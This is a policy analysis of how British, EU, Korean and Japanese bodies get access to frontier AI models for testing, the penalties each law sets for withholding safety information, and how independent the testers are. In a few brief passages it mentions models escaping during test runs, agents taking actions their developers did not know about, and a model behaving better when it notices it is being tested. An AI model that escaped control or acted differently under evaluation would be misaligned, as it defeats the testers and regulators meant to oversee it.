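On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A Commission spokesman said ENISA would not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release about a week earlier, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither the Commission nor the companies have published the terms of access, so it is not known whether ENISA can switch off the classifiers. It is also unclear whether "testing" means looking for dangers in the model or trying it out on European networks.

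In Korea, access went to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which protects the country's networks. The science ministry announced on 3 June that KISA and large Korean companies had joined Project Glasswing (The Straits Times, *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*). Less than two weeks later, the American order blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Nam (2026) described the order as a reason for Korea to develop its own models (*Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). When Anthropic signed its cooperation agreement with the ministry on 18 June, it promised to keep talking to American officials about the restrictions, according to a Korean report carried by HeadTopics. Korea's institute had never tested a model before release, according to the ministry.

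Japan obtained access to Mythos through the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. During a visit to Tokyo in May, he said the Japanese government and its banks would have the model within two weeks (The Straits Times, *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*). The government confirmed in June that it and some banks had received it (Japan Today, *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*). Ministers spoke of strengthening the country's defences against cyber-attacks and did not mention Japan's institute.

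| Model | British institute | AI Office, Korea's institute and Japan's institute | Other agencies in the EU, Korea and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Tested before launch | No known test | KISA and the Japanese government, from June |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Probably tested before release | No known test | ENISA, by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested before release, without cyber classifiers | No known test | ENISA, by 10 September |
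| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access in September | No access in September | No access in September |

The entry for Mythos 5 is an inference from Jones's statement that Anthropic had never bypassed the British institute before Mythos 5.1. Entries marked "no known test" may also miss some tests, because testing bodies do not announce everything they do and anyone can test a public version.

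### What so few cases can show

The British institute gets early and fairly deep access to models without a legal mandate, which shows that a testing body can do so. The cases cannot show how much a mandate would add. Only the EU's law gives anyone a right to access a model, and nobody yet knows how a developer would respond if the Commission used that right.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from two American companies and from models that are unusually good at hacking. Governments treat such models partly as weapons. A developer might be much freer to share a model whose main danger was, say, manipulating its users. The British institute also differs from the other three in several ways at once, so the record doesn't show the effect of any single difference, though it supports some explanations for the gap better than others.

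### Powers that came too late, or did not reach far enough

The EU's powers over models took effect on 2 August, nearly four months after the Mythos announcement. Until then, the Commission could only request access. This explains some of the delay, but not why Britain got access earlier, since the British institute could also only request it.

ENISA had access to Mythos 5 within six weeks of that date, so the new powers may have made Anthropic more willing to reach an agreement. However, the Commission credited "constructive engagement", and Washington had also relaxed its restrictions over the summer, which is enough to explain the timing. The powers belong to the Commission, so ENISA cannot use them to demand a model.

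Since August, the law's limits have mattered more than its starting date. Article 92 covers only models on the EU market, and Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Commission's strongest threat is to keep a model out of the EU, which has no effect on a company that isn't offering it there. A model on general sale would be a fairer test of the law. If OpenAI sells Astra in the EU, the Commission could demand a version without classifiers and compare its results with the British ones. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU.

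This explanation does not apply to Korea and Japan. Both countries' acts were already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos, but neither act gives the country's institute a right to access a model.

### Skill and secure facilities

Developers have good reasons to prefer skilled testers, who may find a serious flaw before customers do and are less likely to let the model escape or leak. The British institute has by far the most to offer. It has a budget of about £66 million a year, Reporter writes, and far more evaluators than Korea's institute or Japan's. The AI Office may be able to hire good contractors, but in November it still seemed to be preparing its methods.

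Developers probably give the British institute deep access, when they give it any, because it is skilled. A developer is unlikely to let a tester switch off its classifiers unless it trusts the tester to run the experiment properly. That trust seems to have survived the failure in July, since the institute still tested Astra before its September release.

But testers' skill cannot explain who was denied access. The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, though it had the same staff and laboratories as in August. The July incident is unlikely to be the reason, because Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Japanese banks that received Mythos also did not have to show that they could evaluate a frontier model.

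### The developer's home government

The timing of access fits the American government's decisions best. Anthropic told the Commission that it needed permission from Washington. An American minister promised Mythos to Japan before Japan received it. The June order interrupted foreign access to the newest models, and the September request put the British institute's access to three more at risk. Access resumed after the White House reversed its decision. No change in British, European, Korean or Japanese law accompanied any of these events.

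Close security ties help a country get a hearing in Washington and probably helped Britain get Mythos Preview so early, but they do not guarantee anything, as the British found in September. The developer's choices also matter. While the White House was blocking a wider release of Mythos in May, OpenAI gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, offered it to Korean agencies and supplied it to large Japanese banks. Either Washington was less worried about that model or OpenAI was more willing to share it.

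Ties with Washington also do not explain why the testing institutes in Korea and Japan did not get the models that other bodies in their countries received. Their own governments may be partly responsible. Ministers in both countries wanted Mythos for cyber-defence and talked about networks and banks. A government with one chance to ask for a scarce model may well request it for the agency that repairs its systems rather than the one that studies AI. Neither country's AI act requires that the institute get a share of the access.

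A legal mandate could therefore require a government that obtains a frontier model to let its own testing body examine the model, which would help the tester without compelling companies to do anything. None of the three laws includes this requirement.

### Fear of handing evidence to an enforcer

A developer may reasonably hesitate to show an unsafe version of its model to an office that can fine it for what the tests reveal, and its lawyers would surely raise that risk. That hesitation would explain why Anthropic dealt with ENISA, which has no powers under Article 92, and why the British institute, which is not a regulator, received so much access.

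There is little direct evidence that fear of punishment leads developers to withhold access, though. In the published accounts of the Mythos talks, the obstacles were American permission, the scope of ENISA's access and the security of both sides' systems. ENISA was also the obvious recipient for a model that finds weaknesses in software, whatever Anthropic thought of the AI Office. If fear of punishment were the main obstacle, Korea's and Japan's institutes should have gained about as much access as the British one, since neither can punish anybody. And ENISA could presumably share what it learns with the Commission, so a developer that wanted to keep evidence from the AI Office would have had reason to keep ENISA out too.

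## What does the power to punish change?

The power to punish matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate. A refusal could cost a very large developer more than a billion dollars in the EU and about the price of a small car in Korea. Japan has no penalty for refusing yet, but its government wants to introduce one.

### One refusal under three laws

Suppose an American company with revenue of $40 billion in its last financial year sells access to a very powerful model in the EU, Korea and Japan. Officials ask for the results of its tests on whether the model can help with a cyber-attack, and the company refuses. Suppose also that the model meets every condition for each law to apply, though this would be far from certain in Korea.

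The European Commission could fine the company for ignoring the request. Korea's science ministry would first have to order the company to submit the results, and could fine it only if it disobeyed the order. Japan's government has no such power yet, but under the proposed amendment it could penalise the company for ignoring a demand for a report.

The table converts the maximum fines using the Bank of Japan's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2026) for the euro and yen on 2 December, and 세계일보's *韓·日 실질환율차 사상 최대…올해 격차 확대 '9월 25.96P'* for the won on 3 December. The won was then at its strongest against the dollar in more than two years, so the Korean fine was worth slightly more in dollars than earlier in 2026.

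| | EU | Korea | Japan (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover | 30 million won | 100 million yen, according to the Nikkei |
| In dollars | $1.2 billion (€1.1 billion) | $22,700 | $622,000 |
| Share of revenue | 3% | 0.00006% | 0.0016% |
| Time the company needs to earn it | 11 days | 18 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Other measures | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Order to stop or correct the breach | Order to take safety measures |
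| Position in early December 2026 | In force | In force, but the grace period suspends most enforcement | No bill yet |

The EU's maximum is about 1,900 times the figure reported for Japan and 53,000 times Korea's. The Japanese figure is not unusual outside Europe. Officials gave the working group a comparison of foreign laws that, according to 日本時事新聞, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million in California and other American states, an amount the company would earn in 13 minutes.

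The Commission would probably impose much less than 3%. Article 101 requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach and to keep the fine proportionate. A company that handed over its results a month late would hardly deserve the maximum, but even a tenth of the maximum would be $120 million for a company with $40 billion in turnover. The percentage applies to the preceding year's turnover, which helps a fast-growing developer. If the company's revenue had doubled from $20 billion last year to $40 billion this year, the maximum would be $600 million.

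Losing a market could cost far more than any of these fines. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and the Commission ordered a complete withdrawal, the company would lose $8 billion a year in sales. If the Commission investigated the company's chatbot instead of the underlying model, it could impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Based on worldwide turnover, the maximum penalty would be about $5.5 million a day, and the total would exceed $1.2 billion after 219 days.

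It is unclear whether Korea's ministry could use its orders to suspend sales. Accounts of the Japanese outline do not mention any power to take a service off the market.

### Why a small fine can still matter

Even if the Korean ministry issued a new order every day for a year, and could fine the company each time it disobeyed, the fines would total only about $8.3 million, or 0.02% of revenue. But the company would then have a public record of deliberately breaking the law. Banks and hospitals may be reluctant to buy from such a supplier, and a public body may have rules against it. Losing one $10 million government contract would cost the company as much as sixteen of the reported Japanese fines.

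Publicity works only if officials name the company, and the Japanese government has not named the companies that ignored its inquiries. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect the AI Office to publicise some of its measures against specific providers. The Commission must also inform the European AI Board about fines "as appropriate", so governments across the EU could take a fine into account when they buy AI.

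A company's local staff may also press headquarters to answer. The Japanese subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic attended the working group's hearing on 11 November, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Their employees need good relations with the government for other business, and a quarrel over one set of test results could strain those relations. The threat of prison would frighten them more than a fine, but the evidence that Japan plans prison sentences is weak. Such a sentence would also be harsh on a manager in Tokyo who had no access to test records in San Francisco.

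A penalty also makes clear that companies must answer, while Japan's current duty to cooperate leaves this unclear. Large companies' lawyers usually advise them to obey a binding order, however small the fine.

### Why a large fine may not

A flat refusal is easy to prove, so few companies would choose it. A developer with something to hide could instead hand over forty test reports and withhold ten. The Commission would have to learn that those ten existed and show that the company left them out intentionally or negligently. An employee might tell the Office through its whistleblower tool, but otherwise the omission could go unnoticed.

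The company could then challenge the fine in court, though the judges could increase it. A case could easily last for years, during which the company might replace the model several times. The fine might still deter other developers, but the Office would not have had the test results when it needed them.

A large but unlikely fine can still be a greater threat than a small, certain one. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of paying the EU's maximum fine, the expected cost would be $120 million, about 190 times the maximum reported for Japan.

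The Commission might, for political reasons, hesitate to impose a very large fine. The American government intervened several times in 2026 over which foreign bodies could use or test American models. It could respond to a billion-dollar fine on an American company with tariffs or other trade measures, which would fall on European businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

The company could also leave the EU. Leaving would make little sense if it earned $8 billion a year there, since the largest possible fine would be less than two months of those sales. If it earned only $800 million, leaving might be cheaper than answering repeated demands. It would still owe any fine for its earlier conduct, but the Commission would find it harder to collect from a company with no customers or property in the EU. European businesses that relied on the model would have to replace it. The Commission's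 threat to restrict a model is therefore weakest when the model earns little in Europe, or when European customers badly need it.

### Companies with no office in the country

Being based abroad does not exempt a developer from the EU or Korean law, and would not exempt one from Japan's proposed law. Infobae reports that the Japanese outline would exempt services with no link to Japan and no expected users there.

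It is harder to make a foreign company pay a fine. Courts do not normally collect fines for another country's government, so officials need something they can reach at home, such as a subsidiary, a bank account or payments from local customers. They can also threaten to restrict the company's future sales. A large market helps with both, so the Commission has an advantage that Korea and Japan could not gain by copying its law.

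Korea requires some foreign developers to appoint a local representative. The ministry can fine a company immediately for failing to appoint one, but if a company withholds its safety results, the ministry must issue an order before it can fine the company.

Accounts of the Japanese outline mention no such requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic already have subsidiaries in Japan, so the gap matters more for a company that sells there only over the internet. If that company ignored both the demand for a report and the resulting fine, the government might have no way to make it pay unless it could block the service or intercept payments from Japanese customers.

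### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its control over the model. Anyone with enough computing power can download a copy, remove the safeguards and run it privately. The developer cannot see what these users do or turn off their copies. If the law makes the developer responsible for safety, a regulator can punish it for publishing a dangerous model but cannot make it recover the copies.

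For example, a laboratory abroad might publish a model that is good at hacking, and someone in Seoul might download it. The laboratory has no Korean customers and keeps no record of users. Unless its total revenue exceeds Korea's threshold, it probably does not have to appoint a representative. Even if the ministry sent the laboratory an order and it obeyed by removing its download page, the person in Seoul would still have the model.

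The EU's duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open-source developers, so the Commission could fine them and order them to withdraw a model. These powers would discourage careless releases by companies that do business in Europe, but would have little effect on an anonymous group or a laboratory with nothing to lose there.

Japan's draft could leave a wider gap, because its duties would fall on companies that provide an information-processing service using AI, and a developer that only publishes weights could argue that it provides no service. The duties would be easier to apply to a Japanese company that offered the model to customers. Officials are reluctant to impose full safety duties on businesses that incorporate someone else's AI, but according to 日本時事新聞, their reasoning assumes that the law already ensures the safety of the original AI. That would not be true of an open-weight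 model from a developer the law does not cover, so the government would have a good argument for making the Japanese company responsible. The company could then screen requests and answers, but it could not know how the developer had trained the model.

Testing bodies can inspect an open-weight model's internal state and retrain it without legal power or anyone's permission. But they can do so only after publication, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model from attackers. The most useful legal duty for open-weight models is therefore one that requires developers to test before release, with a fine large enough to deter them from skipping the tests.

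### Silence and unsafe conduct

A law can punish a company for refusing to answer officials' questions, for neglecting safety, or for both. A hypothetical developer, Careless Ltd, releases a powerful model with almost no testing but answers every official question truthfully. Another, Silent Ltd, ignores officials' letters, though it has tested its model thoroughly and made it safe.

| | Careless Ltd | Silent Ltd |
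|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission can fine it for neglecting its duties | The Commission can fine it for refusing to answer |
| Korea | The ministry can fine it only if it disobeys an order | The ministry can fine it only if it disobeys an order |
| Japan, current act | No penalty | No penalty |
| Japan, proposed | The government can penalise it only if it disobeys an order | The government can penalise it for ignoring a demand for a report |

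Of the three laws, only the EU's directly punishes unsafe conduct by a frontier developer. Under it, the Commission punishes a breach of duty rather than harm, so it could fine a careless developer before anyone was hurt. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution might owe nothing, even after a serious accident.

Silence is much easier to prove than inadequate testing. Officials can penalise Silent Ltd by showing that they sent a letter and the company missed the deadline. To fine Careless Ltd, the Commission has to show that the company's testing was inadequate, which requires people who know how to test a frontier model. The testing body's findings therefore carry more legal weight when the penalty is for unsafe conduct than when it is for silence.

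Japan's proposal to penalise only non-cooperation gives developers little financial reason to be careful before officials contact them. But it has the advantage that a company could admit to poor tests without risking a fine for them. The admission could still lead to an order to improve the tests, and customers might use it in a lawsuit. In the EU, the same admission could support a fine. The Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing to answer as for neglecting safety, so a company cannot expect a smaller fine for staying silent.

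### Does compulsion make developers less candid?

If officials can fine a company for what it tells them, its lawyers will want to write the answers. An engineer might suspect that a model noticed it was being tested and behaved better than usual. She could mention this to a tester in an informal conversation, but the lawyers might cut it from a formal reply because it could turn out to be wrong or lead to more questions. The testers would then get an accurate answer to their exact question but wouldn't learn where to look next.

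Lawyers' advice on the EU rules gives this argument some support. The law firm CMS (2026) cited the "prescriptive submission rules" and structured defence rights in the draft implementing regulation as reasons for companies to prepare early. The lawyers on Mondaq advise companies to train the staff who may have to respond and to check each reply thoroughly before sending it. Companies will not necessarily answer less honestly as a result. Checking can remove mistakes as well as useful hunches, and the threat of a fine for an incomplete answer gives companies a reason to include things they might prefer to omit.

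The main argument for compulsion is that a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation whenever it likes. The British institute had tested successive Anthropic models, but could do nothing when the company did not submit Mythos 5.1. Some companies never cooperate at all, such as those that stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks and then received its copyright questions. Compulsion could hardly make these companies less candid, because they were not talking to the Office in the first place.

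Voluntary answers can also be guarded. A developer still has to worry about lawsuits, competitors and its reputation, and it can leave out whatever it likes without risking a fine. The AI Office reportedly found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered were insufficient, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

Formal requests have produced answers, but not necessarily full ones. Every company that received the safety questions had replied by 9 November. In Japan, where refusal carries no penalty, some companies did not cooperate with official inquiries. This suggests that the threat of a fine helps to get a reply, although the companies and the questions may have been very different. The Office still had to send OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November, perhaps because their lawyers had kept the first answers narrow, or because the companies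 did not know everything their agents had done.

The British institute's experience is the best evidence that goodwill is valuable. OpenAI let the institute test Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. The institute probably learned more from this than it could have from written answers. Anthropic also seems to have searched its own test runs for escaped models without a government order. But Anthropic asked Japan for binding rules, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected legal duties to ruin its relations with testers.

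On balance, this evidence supports a power to compel answers, especially from companies that would otherwise stay silent. It is still unknown whether compulsion makes the answers less candid, because the Commission has not published the replies. The Office could find out by testing a model itself and comparing the results with the developer's answers.

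## Are these bodies independent of industry and of politics?

None of the three testing bodies is independent of its government. Each is part of a department that also promotes the AI industry, or of an agency under one. No developer runs any of them, but the institutes in Korea and Japan rely on developers' goodwill to get models before release. The EU's strongest guarantees of independence apply to its scientific panel, which only advises the AI Office.

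### Four kinds of independence

A testing body can be independent in some ways and not in others:

- From developers: the testers have no financial interest in the result, and no company can influence what they find.
- From the minister or commissioner in charge: politicians cannot choose which models to test or change the conclusions.
- In budget and appointments: nobody can cut the body's money or dismiss its head because of an unwelcome finding.
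- In publication: the body decides for itself what to make public.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, treat independence from industry and independence from states as separate problems. The UN panel they criticise had named its donors, but they point out that this does not control the donors' influence.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial ties, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. For example, a researcher who owns shares in a developer can declare them and leave the test to a colleague, but an official who knows that the minister wants a Korean model to do well has no comparable interest to declare.

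Independence is also different from power. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades oversight bodies on both with a single scale, which runs from no specified independence or authority to independence guaranteed by statute with comprehensive powers. The AI Office is hard to place on that scale because it has strong powers but very little formal independence.

### What statutory independence looks like

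Every EU country must have an independent data protection authority. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) traces this requirement to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and to a Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108. The authority must also have powers of investigation, and can enter a company's premises, audit it, and order it to hand over information.

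The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars members of a national data protection authority from taking instructions from anyone. Each country must give its authority its own staff and a separate, public budget. Members serve for at least four years, and a government can remove one early only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. The authority must also publish a report on its work every year.

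The Court of Justice has upheld this kind of protection against a government. In 2014, under an earlier law, it ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by replacing its data protection supervisor with a new authority before his term ended.

| | EU data protection authority | AI Office | Korea's institute | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can direct it | Nobody outside it | The Commission | The science ministry | The economy ministry, with the Cabinet Office leading on AI policy |
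| Budget | Separate and public | Within a Commission department | Within ETRI's structure | Within IPA's structure |
| Protection for its head | Fixed term, with narrow grounds for dismissal | None in the AI Act | None in the AI Basic Act | None in the AI act |
| Who decides what to publish | The authority | The Commission | The institute, but companies can refuse | The act does not say |

An independent authority can still be slow or lenient. Ireland's data protection authority supervises many of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Other countries' authorities have used a joint board to overrule some of its decisions. A minister who finds an independent authority too timid cannot order it to do more.

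### The AI Office answers to the Commission

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, calls the Office a "quasi-agency" because its legal and practical autonomy do not match. The Office has its own name and tasks, but its department's annual plan guides its priorities and resources. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

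The department that polices AI in the EU also promotes it. Munch's *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) describes the Office as part of an effort both to foster AI and to protect the public interest. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, is responsible for "Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy" (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). Technological sovereignty means relying less on foreign technology, so Virkkunen has to help European developers catch up while policing both them and their American competitors.

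Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) warns that the Commission might enforce the rules too leniently against American companies to avoid retaliation from Washington, or punish them unfairly in the belief that this would make Europe less dependent. The Commission has given way to American pressure before. In July 2021 it suspended work on a digital levy after threats of tariffs, and in 2024 it removed sovereignty requirements from a proposed certificate for cloud services after the United States threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts.

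There is no public evidence that the Commission has softened its enforcement of the AI Act for such reasons. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November, despite the year's disputes with Washington over access to models. A large fine would be a harder test, because the commissioners who would have to approve it also conduct trade policy. The company would probably call the fine protectionism, and the Commission could not reply that an independent regulator had imposed it.

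The Commission also controls what the public learns. Anyone can ask for its documents, but EU law lets it withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests. A developer could easily argue that releasing a bad test result would cause such harm.

The European Parliament considered a more independent body before the EU adopted the Act. PYMNTS reports a plan for an AI Office that would be a little short of a full agency. It would be independent but accountable to Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states. Conservative members had resisted an agency because of its cost. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that some members again had doubts when the Commission later proposed to extend its own powers over AI systems through the Omnibus.

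Several critics still want an agency. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) argue that EU digital enforcement is vulnerable to political interference when independence matters most. Zenner runs the office of a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is an independent analyst. They propose a Digital Enforcement Agency, partly because more than 300 EU and national bodies now share the work. Koomen told Euronews that many of these bodies lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently.

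That fragmentation is less of a problem for general-purpose models, because only the Commission can enforce the rules for them. But nobody else can step in if the Commission gives way to pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the EU's institutions as adequately resilient because other national authorities may compensate for one that fails, but they could not do so in a case about a frontier model.

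An agency would not necessarily be neutral either. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, argues that a stronger EU body would also help secure digital and technological sovereignty. An agency with that aim would have the same conflict of roles as Virkkunen.

Bruegel considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, ideal for an independent agency because it faces intense political pressure and its legal framework is stable. The AI Act faces similar pressure, but it may be too early to give it an independent agency because its framework is less settled. The EU amended it this summer and has barely begun to enforce it.

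### What the scientific panel adds

The EU's scientific panel, which advises the Office, has 60 members who do not work for the Commission. Article 68 of the EU AI Act forbids them to seek or take instructions when they carry out their tasks. Data protection authorities have almost the same guarantee, but they also have their own budgets and staff.

The Commission chose the panel's members from applicants to a public call, under the rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Each EU country, and each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, should have between one and three members if suitable people apply. These countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel. Of the 60 experts on the Commission's list, 11 are from outside these countries, including two Americans, two Britons and one Chinese national. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair,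 but the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Most members work at universities, though some come from AI safety organisations. One is Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which announced his appointment in CAIS (2026). Ten members belong to a single European network of AI researchers, according to ELLIS (2026). People who share a network may also share assumptions about which risks matter, and declarations of financial interests would not reveal those assumptions. Belonging to the network does not make members any less independent of developers.

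During their two-year terms, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare anything that others might reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant circumstances of their close family. The Commission must publish these declarations. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research service, checks for conflicts before a member takes on a task.

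These rules still allow some ties to industry. A scientist could leave a developer in May and join the panel in June. A company could also fund a member's university department without contracting with the member, although the member might still have to declare the funding.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had warned the Commission about such ties in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It argued that AI companies had invested so heavily in universities and think tanks that the Commission could not "manage" conflicts of interest and would have to exclude everyone who had one. In March 2024, a drug company won a case at the Court of Justice over the impartiality of experts who had advised the EU on its product. The Council warned that an AI developer could use the same argument to overturn a decision that relied on a biased panel member.

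The Commission's October 2024 draft rules for its panel of scientific experts required the absence of any conflict of interest, but the final version requires only independence from model providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reports significant changes on this point.

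The ICCL thought the Commission would have no trouble finding excellent academics without conflicts. That may be true for law or statistics, but it's much less likely for testing frontier models, where much of the expertise comes from developers. A complete ban would have made the panel more independent but probably less able to challenge a developer's technical claims. The final rules seem a reasonable compromise, provided that the secretariat keeps members away from cases involving their former employers.

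The panel depends heavily on the AI Office, which it advises. If the panel wants information from a developer, a third of its members must back the request, and the Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The Office must give reasons for a refusal and report regularly on these decisions to the European AI Board. It also decides whether to act on the panel's alerts. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide pay only for tasks the Office has requested. The Commission decides whether to renew members' terms.

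One panel member may also be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, to that post, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and the same name is on the list of panel members. If he holds both posts, he advises the Office from inside and sits on the panel meant to give it an outside view. The conflict rules do not clearly forbid this, because their specific bans concern ties to AI providers.

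The panel has an advantage because the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, except where they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to cover an opinion the Commission finds awkward.

### Korea's institute and the national champions

Korea's science ministry oversees both the institute and the competition for sovereign AI models, so a bad safety result for one of those models would embarrass the ministry as well as the developer. The institute's host, ETRI, also has mixed roles, since its main job is to develop technology for Korean industry.

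Government and industry also have personal links. Before Bae Kyunghoon became science minister in 2025, he led LG AI Research, one of the three teams that advanced in August 2026. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that he influenced the judging or the institute's tests. But outsiders cannot check, because the institute has not published safety results for any of the competing models. If it had its own right to publish, it could settle such doubts by releasing them.

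The government's wider priorities also favour growth. In September, the Korea JoongAng Daily found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects for 2026 directly addressed possible harms, and that together they received about 1.4 billion won of a 9.9 trillion won budget. The newspaper counted only projects that directly mention AI's adverse effects, so it may have left out the institute. A science ministry official said the proposed 2027 budget had more such projects if those on safety and reliability were included. Even so, researchers told the newspaper that funding was easier to get for work that helped the industry. People at the institute work in the same research system and may reach the same conclusion.

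Korea's institute is also only partly independent of developers. It needs their consent to test unreleased models, it will share computing infrastructure with Kakao, and it lets companies refuse publication. It may have to accept those terms as long as no law gives it access to models.

### Japan's institute and its director

Japan's institute is part of IPA, an agency of the economy ministry, whose main task is to help Japanese industry. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 minutes of the government's expert panel on AI strategy list the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, beside the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, a co-founder of the model developer Sakana AI and the president of a data centre company.

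She therefore helps to shape the strategy alongside companies whose products her institute might test. She may find it hard to announce that a product is dangerous if it is central to a strategy she helped to write, although this is not a financial conflict and the panel benefits from hearing about safety from someone who works on it. When the institute opened in 2024, she was also an executive at the insurer Sompo Japan. An insurer mostly uses AI rather than developing frontier models, so that post created less of a conflict than a job at a developer would have. The April minutes mention only her role at the institute.

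The ruling party's proposal to enlarge the institute would strengthen its independence in some ways and weaken it in others. The institute would gain the authority to hire its own experts, and regular grants from both the economy ministry and the Cabinet Office would make it harder for either one to cut off its money. But officials on loan from other ministries could later return to departments that promote the products they had tested. Tests commissioned by developers would also create a new tie to industry, particularly if the developers paid for them and could go elsewhere after a bad result.

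### Can a government close or redirect a testing body?

A government can quickly change the mission of a body that has no statute, as the US did with its institute in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks without needing a vote in Congress. He said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary work with developers and its tests for cyber and biological risks. Its new tasks included assessing the AI of foreign rivals and resisting foreign rules that the commerce department considered a burden on American companies. The British government had also renamed its institute that February, replacing "Safety" with "Security" and dropping bias and freedom of speech from its work.

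Changing the AI Act takes longer. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *MARLA* (2026) cites the final regulation with a date of 8 July. The process took almost eight months, and opponents could object during the public debate. Legislators strengthened the Office this time, but they could use the same procedure to weaken it.

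The Act protects the Office's powers better than the Office itself. Its definition of the Office refers to the Commission's founding decision of January 2024, which the Commission can amend on its own. The Commission could probably rename the Office or split it between departments and still have every power and duty in the Act. It could also move evaluators to projects that promote AI, as long as it could claim that enforcement still had "adequate resources". The scientific panel is safer in this respect, because Article 68 requires the Commission to have one.

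The institutes in Korea and Japan have weaker protection, because neither country's act requires the government to maintain an institute. Korea's act does list tasks for its institute, so a minister who wanted to give it a completely different mission might have to explain how that mission fitted those tasks. Japan's planned amendment could protect its institute, but how much depends on whether it requires the government to maintain one or only permits it to.

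If Congress had written the American institute's tasks into a statute, Lutnick would have needed Congress's consent to remove them, but he could still have chosen a director who put less effort into some of them.

### The case for staying close to government

Testers who work inside a government can get an urgent finding to the people who can act on it. The EU's scientific panel met with Virkkunen in October, and four weeks later the Office included the panel's questions in its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside body might have spent that time persuading the Commission to listen. In Japan, Murakami wants those who direct AI strategy to use the information her institute obtains, and she can press for that from her seat on the expert panel.

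A separate agency can also become isolated from the officials who make policy, or pursue aims that conflict with theirs. EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can give an agency, so the Commission might have to keep the decision to recall a model even if a separate agency existed. There is also a democratic argument for this, because recalling a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for that choice.

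In some countries, access to classified information, such as information about nerve agents, is another good reason for a testing body to be close to government. The AI Office gains less from this than the British institute does, because most intelligence in Europe belongs to the member states, not the Commission. Security clearances could also give an independent body some access, though intelligence agencies might share less with it.

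These arguments support close ties between testers and decision-makers, but such ties do not require a minister to control the testers' findings. A government could give the head of a testing body a fixed term and a right to publish results that contain no secrets, without slowing the tests. That right could include reporting that a company supplied too little evidence for a conclusion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators accept this as a valid finding, so that a company cannot get a passing result by withholding information.
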